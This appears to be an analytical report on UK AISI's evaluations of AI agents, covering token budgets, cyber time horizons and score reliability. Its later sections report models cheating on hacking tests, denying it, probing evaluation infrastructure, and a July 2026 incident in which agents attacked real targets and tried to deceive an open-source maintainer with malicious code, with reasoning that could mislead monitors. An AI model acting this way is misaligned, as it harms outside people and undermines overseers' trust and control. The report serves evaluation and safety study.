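Letting the agent submit more than once raised scores on all five benchmarks. Compared with the first submission alone, the average gain was 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on Terminal-Bench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

These gains are consistent with the flat token curves for HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The agent could submit repeatedly at every budget on those curves, and on both benchmarks three or four submissions brought 90% of the benefit. The agent probably found most of the better answers before the usual budget ran out. An evaluator who allows only one submission would miss them however many tokens the agent had.

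Oracle feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. The agent had no tools for checking its answers, so being told that one was wrong gave it new information. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which an agent could have solved by elimination. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

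Feedback is realistic only for some users. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, and a programmer can run tests. Someone asking a question that nobody has answered can't tell the agent whether its answer is correct, so the scores with feedback are higher than the agent would achieve for that user.

Even the scores without feedback rely on some hindsight, because a run counts as solved if any of its submissions was right, including one the agent later replaced with a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues also scored these runs by their first or last submission alone, which they consider closer to real use. Scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so a user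 without an oracle could get part of the benefit.

Choosing the best score also favors answers that were graded too high by mistake. GPT-4o-mini graded HealthBench, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out because they go in both directions, which is true of an average but not of a maximum. For some analyses, the researchers counted a HealthBench answer as a success if it scored at least 0.38. With errors of this size, an answer that deserves 0.30 would pass about 37% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 99% of the time. The researchers found that errors tended to cluster on the same questions, which makes the problem smaller, but HealthBench's gains from repetition are still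 hard to trust. The grading of Humanity's Last Exam was much more accurate, with one false pass among 2,186 wrong answers.

### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator can use a token budget serially, on one long run, or in parallel, on several shorter ones. To compare the two approaches fairly, McFadyen and colleagues held the total budget B fixed and calculated pass@k for k runs of B/k tokens each. With 10 million tokens, for example, the agent could have one run of 10 million or ten runs of 1 million.

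Suppose one task takes at least 3 million tokens, and the agent solves it 60% of the time when given enough. A single run of 10 million tokens then has a 60% chance of solving it, while ten runs of 1 million have no chance. Suppose another task needs few tokens, but the agent finds the right approach in only 10% of runs and rarely recovers from a bad start. One long run might solve it 25% of the time, while ten short runs would have about a 65% chance of at least one success.

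The benchmarks contain both kinds of task:

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, same total budget | Budget at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

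On the last three benchmarks, agents have to build something step by step, and splitting the budget across several runs helps only when each run is long enough to finish the task.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the token budget across several runs, and some did worse. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did better with one run of 10 million tokens than with ten runs of 1 million. Opus 4.6 also did better with one long run on Terminal-Bench. The FrontierMath result could depend on just one or two of the 12 problems, so the Terminal-Bench result, which covers 86 tasks, is stronger evidence.

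*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a second paper by some of the same researchers, offers an explanation. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at individual tasks and found that successful runs of the same task use fairly similar numbers of tokens. If a long run were just a series of independent short tries, these numbers would vary widely, with some successes very early and others very late. The chance of success on a task stays low and then climbs over a narrow range of budgets. The curve for a whole benchmark looks smooth because different tasks reach this range at different points. Short runs can't replace a long one on a task whose range begins above their token limit.

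This makes pass@10 with a small token cap a poor test for dangerous capabilities that require long attempts, even though ten failures look more convincing than one.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves tasks that older models could not (reach), solves the same tasks more often (reliability) or solves them with fewer tokens (efficiency). McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it, which excludes single lucky successes. They measured reliability and efficiency only on tasks within reach.

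The table gives the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty. The analysis also includes the capture-the-flag tasks, but leaves out The Last Ones because it is a single task.

| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
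| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on every benchmark and reliability on all but HealthBench, while efficiency improved on four of the six. The researchers conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. Reach and reliability improved most on the harder tasks in the capture-the-flag set, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench.

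Reach and efficiency are hard to separate because reach depends on the token cap. If an older model needs 80 million tokens for a hacking task and a newer one needs 40 million, only the newer model can solve it under a cap of 50 million. The study would count this as a gain in reach, even though the newer model just needed fewer tokens. Some of the 49-point gain on the capture-the-flag tasks may likewise come from greater efficiency, since the newest model used a quarter as many output tokens per solution as the oldest.

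Progress was also uneven. According to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

The July post adds a finding that is not in the paper. AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The data covered 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship was roughly a power law,

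tokens ∝ (human time)^a,

with a between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a task takes a person twice as long, an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, which takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. The fact that longer tasks need more tokens could also explain why success rises with the logarithm of the budget. If a benchmark has as many tasks that take one to two hours as tasks that take two to four, each doubling of the budget gives agents enough tokens for a similar number of additional tasks.

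AISI illustrates the trend with round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. These figures rise faster than an exponent of 1.0, which would make token use proportional to task length. Starting from 30 million tokens for 20 hours, a proportional rule would put a 40-hour week at 60 million tokens, not billions. The round figures are therefore unsuitable for setting an evaluation budget.

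The fit also has weaknesses. It leaves out tasks that no agent solved, and AISI capped compute on its hacking runs, so the successes that needed the most compute are missing. This would make the measured slope too shallow. Easy tasks have more successful runs, so it is more likely that one of them used unusually little compute, which would make the slope too steep. AISI notes that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and that the trend may not hold in other fields. It also reports that the length of hacking tasks models can complete appears to grow faster with a larger compute budget.

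### How much depends on the agent

All the results in the main experiment come from one simple agent. McFadyen and colleagues chose it to show what basic, repeatable methods can do, and they describe their scores as a conservative lower bound. They did not test agents that explore several approaches at once or use a second model to check their work.

This makes the flat curves harder to interpret. HealthBench scores may have levelled off because the models lacked medical knowledge, because the grader could not recognise better answers, or because the agent had no useful way to use more tokens. It had no search tool, for example, so it could reconsider its answer but not look anything up.

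AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. *AutoDataBench* (2026) provides some support. Its agents have to write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. When Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its average score on 24 assignments rose from 0.18 to 0.54. Most of the improvement came from setting the right difficulty, which an agent can find only by trying a draft task on the other model and adjusting it. The extra time helped because the agent could run more of these checks.

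### Recommendations and minimum informative budgets

The first of McFadyen and colleagues' three recommendations is to report performance over a range of budgets. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown likewise argues for replacing single scores with curves, and for updating developers' safety frameworks to account for heavy use of compute. Testing agents with larger token budgets can be expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 each. AISI's hacking runs with a cap of 50 million tokens could cost up to $60 each.

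The second recommendation is to treat the number of submissions, the feedback and the split between long and short runs as part of the test, and to document and justify them. Few evaluators do so. Of the 61 published sources the researchers examined, 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 46% no number of submissions per run. They found none of these details for the hacking tests in AISI's 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

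The third is to compare successive models at equal token budgets across a wide range. If an evaluator tests both an old and a new model only at 1 million tokens, the comparison is equal but may hide most of the progress. If the old model gets 1 million tokens and the new one gets 50 million, the evaluator can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model rather than the larger budget.

AISI says it now tests leading models at several budgets and reports reach and reliability at each. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it plans to define by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more compute. Suppose a model can solve 40% of tasks with 5 million tokens, 48% with 10 million and 49% with either 20 or 40 million. A test with 20 million tokens would be informative, but a low score at 5 million could just reflect the token limit.

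The right budget is likely to change with each generation of models. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that some models now keep improving beyond the largest amount of compute they used per task in training, and that this makes dangerous abilities much harder to test. A budget at which last year's model levelled off might cut off this year's model while it is still improving. To find out, AISI would have to run each new model past the old limit, and it reported in August that some leading-edge tests already need hundreds of millions of tokens.

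AISI therefore also wants to forecast results at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens in total, while the full test, with five runs at each of 107 tasks and a cap of 50 million tokens per run, could use almost 27 billion. But they also found it hard to predict which new tasks a model will become able to solve, and for a safety test those are often the tasks that matter. AISI does not appear to have settled on a method. As of late November 2026, its blog listed no post defining the smallest budgets that give informative results.

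## Measuring cyber time horizons under a fixed budget

In May 2026, AISI published estimates of how fast models' time horizons on hacking tasks are growing. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert needs. AISI's studies of test-time compute led it to recommend large token budgets, but for these estimates it kept a small budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also used a simple scaffold, and it knew that both choices lowered the results.

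### From task times to a doubling rate

AISI uses its set of separate hacking tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on every task and fits a curve to the results, because success generally becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In July, AISI described this curve as a type of logistic curve, which in its basic form is

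success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ h)),

where h is the length of the task in minutes, a sets the general level of success, and b sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of the length. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. With a = 5 and b = 0.9, for example, it is about 16 minutes, and the curve falls to 50% at about 47 minutes. AISI's actual estimate of the 80% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also 16 minutes.

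AISI estimates the uncertainty by randomly resampling both tasks and runs 1,000 times. It then fits an exponential trend to the time horizons of the models that were the most capable of their time. If the doubling time is D months, the horizon after t months is the starting horizon times 2^(t/D). AISI describes the trend as an imperfect model of past results, not a prediction.

### A shrinking doubling time

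In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* publicised the figure. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one.

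The February estimate didn't depend much on any single model, since leaving any one out gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The February estimate was also close to the 4.2 months AISI calculated from METR's software tasks. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above both of AISI's trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

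Other tests suggest that the jump was not just an artifact of AISI's tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, so they provide weaker evidence about other parts of an attack.

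### Why AISI kept the cap

Keeping the cap lets AISI compare new models with old ones. AISI has results for models going back to November 2022 on its easier hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens. If it had given only the newest models 50 million tokens, part of the apparent progress would have come from the larger budget.

AISI's other reason for the cap is that success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. If a model solves nearly everything up to that length, its success rate never falls to 80% on these tasks, so a horizon of 15 hours fits the results about as well as one of 100 hours.

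The cap solves this problem by making models fail more often, but a model that runs out of tokens on a ten-hour task might have completed it with more. The horizon therefore partly measures how much the model can do with 2.5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues point out that small budgets are still informative about misuse by people with few resources, while large budgets are informative about what well-resourced attackers could achieve. A government preparing for well-resourced attackers needs to test models with the larger budget.

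In March, AISI had already warned that evaluations with too small a budget underestimate horizons. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes similar evidence from the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon was 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 but thought this probably still underestimated the rate of progress.

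### How a cap can distort a trend

If a cap lowered every model's horizon by the same proportion, it would make all the models look weaker but leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time changes if the cap costs newer models more than older ones. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months:

| Release | Horizon with a large budget | If the cap halves every horizon | If the cap costs newer models more |
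|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Month 6 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Month 12 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Doubling time | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |

In the last column, the cap doesn't lower the first model's measured horizon, but it cuts the next model's by half and the newest model's by three quarters. An evaluator would conclude that progress was half as fast as it really was, even though every model had the same budget, tasks and scaffold.

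This pattern is to be expected because longer tasks need more tokens, so the cap matters most for the models that could otherwise complete them. Weaker models often stop making progress long before they reach the cap. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that, in the international exercise, the success rates of two openly released models began to level off after only about 150,000 tokens.

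A cap can also exaggerate progress, because a newer model that needs fewer tokens may finish a task within the cap when an older model would run out. Newer models use fewer output tokens per solved hacking task, so some of the growth in AISI's capped horizons probably comes from efficiency. Determining whether a cap makes progress look slower or faster overall requires measuring the trend at more than one budget.

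### The trend at 50 million tokens

In AISI's July 2026 comparison, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The smaller budget had also made progress look slower. Among models released over the past year, the time horizon doubled about 1.6 times as often at the larger budget.

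The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that cyber time horizons double every 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. At 79 days per doubling, the middle of the first range, the horizon takes about seven months to grow from 2 to 14 hours. A defender who relied on the capped figure would therefore be about seven months behind what a well-funded attacker could already do.

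The July figures also suggest that the cap became important recently. At 79 days per doubling, the horizon doubles about 4.6 times a year. A trend 60% steeper adds another 2.8 doublings a year, or a factor of about seven, which is enough to account for the present gap between 2 and 14 hours. The two trend lines would therefore have been close together a year earlier. This calculation is rough, but it fits AISI's finding that newer models make better use of extra tokens.

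Changing the period and models used to fit the trend seems to have shortened the doubling time at least as much as raising the budget did. Even with the old cap, the July doubling time was 67 to 91 days (2.2 to 3.0 months), much shorter than the 4.7 months AISI had estimated in February. The July trend covers only the past year's models, including GPT-5.5, which had broken the older trend. Differences in how AISI fitted the curves may also have contributed. AISI's check of leaving out one model at a time could not show the effect of changing the period and models, because it kept the same period and included no later models.

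Factors other than the token budget also limit a model's time horizon. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task grow roughly in proportion to the time a human needs, or somewhat more slowly. If tokens were the only constraint, a 20-fold increase in the budget should have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold, but it lengthened only about sevenfold. Some tasks presumably remained too hard for the models. The scaffold may also have held them back, and AISI varied only the budget, so even the 14-hour figure may be too low.

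When AISI tests a new model with a budget of 50 million tokens, the same runs also yield a score at 2.5 million, so it can use the larger budget and keep its results comparable. For older models, however, AISI may have only short runs. In the data McFadyen and colleagues used, the hacking runs with 50 million tokens cover ten models, the oldest from April 2025. The larger budget therefore gives a better picture of each model but a shorter history from which to estimate a trend.

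### Too few long tasks

The 14-hour figure is also uncertain because the longest task in the May set takes 12 hours. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, it must have extended the curve beyond its data. It used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values and can produce a horizon even when a model rarely fails. This may be how AISI estimated a horizon at 50 million tokens after saying in May that it could not do so without the cap. But with few failures, the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve and the strength of the penalty.

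Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. If it could solve 80% of all possible hacking tasks of that length, it would still have a 26% chance (0.8^6) of solving all six in a random sample. So its 80% time horizon could be near the length of these tasks or far beyond it.

That result is also hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of only 2 hours at the same budget. AISI may have taken the 2-hour figure from its fitted trend, which Mythos Preview could exceed. Or the model may have failed enough shorter tasks to lower its whole curve. An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed 27% of its attempts at expert-level tasks even with 50 million tokens, so task length is an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model. AISI also notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly.

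The human times are also least reliable for the long tasks, since AISI has only a few timed human results for the six longest. If experts overestimated all tasks by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change. But overestimating the long tasks more than the short ones would make progress look too fast, whereas a cap can make it look too slow. For example, suppose the frontier horizon rose from 1 to 8 hours in a year, but experts had estimated that the 8-hour tasks would take 16. AISI would see four doublings instead of three and report a doubling time of three months instead of four.

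Longer tasks, each timed with more experts, would help with both problems, because models would again fail some tasks even without a tight cap. In May, AISI had only two cyber ranges and did not use them to estimate horizons. It has since built a series of harder ones, but each range adds only one long task, and timing several experts on a 20-hour attack is expensive. As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer horizon estimate, so the published figures did not include GPT-6 Astra.

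## Cheating, and the 2026 incident during a cyber test

A model's score can be too low because of a tight token budget or too high because of cheating. If the scorer checks only for the flag, an agent that looks up a published solution gets the same credit as one that reverse-engineers the program. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, measured how often models try to cheat.

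### Counting the attempts

AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut the task should not permit, by an action that is out of scope or against the rules. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Common forms were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI had not prompted any models to cheat.

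The security news site CyberScoop lists the five models as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Each made 475 runs, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five tried to cheat in some runs. The reported rates include 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol (the news digest 0dev) and 7.8% for Mythos Preview (ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*).

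If the runs were independent, each rate would have a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The gap between the two OpenAI models could then easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that training methods matter a good deal. But five models from two developers are too few to rule out a link, and the data come only from hacking tasks.

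AISI used a language model as a monitor to read the reasoning and actions in each run and label any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that staff had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

AISI does not state the estimated miss rate, which readers would need to correct the figures. If the monitor catches a share s of cheating runs and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, and p is the true cheating rate, then

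flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose the monitor flags 14.1% of all runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The true cheating rate is then about 17% if the monitor catches 80% of cheating runs, and about 27% if it catches half. But if it catches 95% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, the true rate is only about 10%. The monitor's rates are therefore lower bounds only if false alarms are rare. The cheating that staff found by hand was probably the more obvious kind. If so, the monitor misses more cheating than the calibration suggests.

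Asking models whether they cheated can't replace monitoring them, because they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* interprets this as most models refusing to admit wrongdoing, but AISI says some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

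### How cheating raises a score

AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports, though reviewers can only remove cheating they recognise. They can spend most of their time on successful runs, because a failed attempt to cheat doesn't raise the score.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a run in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent found the flag in 50 of 100 runs but cheated in eight of those 50. Counting the eight as failures gives a success rate of 42%. Excluding them gives 42 out of 92, or 46%. The agent might have succeeded in some of those eight runs without the shortcut, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 42% to 50%. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and run the task again. AISI does not say which method it uses.

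Some methods for bringing out a model's full ability can also inflate its score by giving it more chances to cheat. Repeated attempts do this. If an agent can't solve a task honestly but has a 3% chance of cheating successfully on each independent attempt, its pass@1 on that task is 3% and its pass@10 is 26%. Large token budgets and extra tools may have a similar effect.

In one test in the study, AISI accidentally set an impossible task, and the agent kept looking for a way round it until it tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage. AISI then strengthened its own systems, but this didn't protect other people on the internet.

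### The incident of July 2026

A more serious incident began four days after AISI published the cheating study. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one when some of the agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and deceive its maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer caught the code and rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

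The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Its count of 19 unsanctioned actions, combined with the number of Mythos 5 runs affected from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), gives this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
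|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for the other five models are weak evidence that they would behave better, because each model had only about nine runs. A model that acted like this in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, would have a 12% chance of never doing so in nine runs.

The Mythos 5 runs were not independent either, because one agent left messages and material online that later agents used. Nine in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often an isolated agent would go out of scope. The same problem could distort pass@k scores, which assume independent attempts.

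AISI gave several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions made it look impossible without going out of scope. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that these instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway in seven of ten such runs. A task with this fault rewards breaking the rules, because obeying them rules out the intended solution. But some agents also went out of scope when their instructions were correct. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

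### Two settings for measuring maximum capability

AISI had chosen two settings that made the incident possible. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity, so that these filters would not hide what the models could do. The agents used a connection AISI had given them, so they did not escape from their sandbox.

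AISI says these choices "have been common practice in frontier AI evaluations". There is good evidence for this in the case of the filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems, also describes running cyber evaluations without the filters as standard.

The evidence is weaker for open internet access. In Anthropic's four cases, the models had internet access only because of a misconfiguration, and had been told they had none. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had considered the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

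Such incidents can also go unnoticed for months. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. AISI said it would audit its own past evaluations for similar behaviour.

### What AISI changed

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it was able to resume most evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI says it has made the three changes it promised in August:

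- It has tightened controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify rather than grant by default. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI has cut internet access in its capture-the-flag evaluations.
- It monitors evaluations as they run, with the aim of flagging or blocking out-of-scope actions before they do harm.
- It has reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. In August it had promised extra checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

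AISI turns off the developers' filters when it measures maximum capability, as it did for the Zero Energy results it published in December. This is reasonable if the environment is secure, because the filters then don't have to protect outsiders. AISI (2026) wrote in its October summary of the alignment investigation that environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### Why the model went ahead

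*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains why AISI can't rely on the model's own judgement. The researchers added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test to the summary that context compaction produces. Then they let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tool results.

Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When asked directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack made this much less frequent, but Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. An instruction in the original prompt might work better than one in a summary.

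Mythos 5 often justified its actions by treating ordinary facts as evidence that its target was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the errors always favoured carrying on with the task. Such reasoning could weaken real-time monitoring, since a monitor that reads it may accept the excuse. They note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident for this reason.

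They also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target | Main reason given in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
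| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is not very reassuring, because the model mostly held back when an attack looked impractical. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

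Another reason GPT-6 Astra is difficult to judge is that it might act differently on real systems. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated, but in that case they were real. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

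### Full elicitation against containment

Simulation lets AISI study this behaviour without risk to outsiders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes such a test, run before that model's release. Simulations show what an agent will attempt, but they are a poor way to measure capability because another language model makes up the result of every command. An exploit may succeed in the simulation only because success is plausible, so AISI still needs real software in a closed network to find out whether it works.

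Closing the network may lower scores because agents can no longer look up documentation or download tools, as a real attacker could. AISI can install common tools in advance, but it can't anticipate every tool an agent might use. A closed network also stops agents from searching for solutions, a common way to cheat. Suppose a model solves 50% of tasks with an open network and 42% with a closed one, and five of the eight lost percentage points came from looked-up answers. Only the other three points reflect a loss of measured ability.

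Real-time monitoring can also lower scores if it mistakenly stops runs in which the agent isn't cheating. With a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, a 500-step run has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999^500). Scores would fall most on the longest tasks, for which AISI wants larger budgets. Pausing the run while a person checks the alarm would avoid most of the loss, but it takes staff time. Checking that tasks are solvable, by contrast, makes tests both safer and more accurate.

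In August, AISI said it wanted to keep the realism these evaluations need while constraining them appropriately. It does not appear to have published an estimate of how the new controls affect scores. It could make one by rerunning older models under these controls and comparing their new and earlier scores, after removing any cheating. This would not require giving any agent open internet access again, but it might underestimate the effect on newer models that make better use of it.

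If AISI ran the two Astra models under the new controls, their perfect results on Zero Energy suggest that strong models can still do very well in a contained test. The controls matter more for tasks that a model still fails, because the model may lack a tool it needs rather than the ability.

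## When a test score is a lower bound

AISI usually treats an agent's score as a lower bound on what the model can do, but undetected cheating and other faults can make a score too high. Whether a score is a lower bound therefore depends on how the evaluator ran the test.

### Why a score is usually a lower bound

Let E be the set of all feasible set-ups for a model, meaning every combination of prompt, tools, scaffold and budget that a user could give it. Let s(e) be the model's true success rate with set-up e. Capability is then the best of these rates:

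capability = max s(e), over all e in E.

An evaluator can try only some of the possible set-ups, so the highest success rate they find is a lower bound on capability, which is the success rate with the best possible set-up. If three scaffolds succeed 20%, 30% and 35% of the time, the capability is at least 35%. Trying a fourth scaffold might raise this figure but can't lower it.

What counts as feasible depends on the user. A state can fine-tune a model on secret data, which a novice can't do, so the same score may be a lower bound on what the state could get from the model but too high for the novice. Evaluators also have to decide how much further training to allow, because with enough of it a model could learn almost anything, and the result would reveal little about the model the developer released.

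### How a score can be too high

Suppose an agent gets credit for 30 of 50 hacking tasks, or 60%. A reviewer reads the transcripts and finds some undeserved successes:

- In three tasks, the agent only had to name the vulnerable server out of four, and it guessed. These tasks don't measure hacking ability.
- In four tasks, the agent found a published solution online.
- In five tasks, the agent succeeded only because the software told it that its first answer was wrong, which a real attacker would not have learned.

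That leaves 18 sound successes, or 36%. To keep the score a lower bound, the evaluator should count the other 12 tasks as failures instead of leaving them out.

Other problems can't be seen in a transcript. A model may have seen the answers in training. AISI acknowledged this risk for the public tasks in its software tests of o1, and suggested measuring the effect by comparing scores on public and private tasks. An evaluator may also have tuned the prompt on the test tasks. Only testing on new tasks can then show how much of the score was luck.

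Too few runs can also make a score too high. An agent that succeeds in three of ten runs scores 30%, but the result shows with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is above about 9%. Choosing the best of several set-ups makes an inflated score more likely, because the winner may just have been lucky. The evaluator can correct for this by running the winning set-up again and reporting only the new runs.

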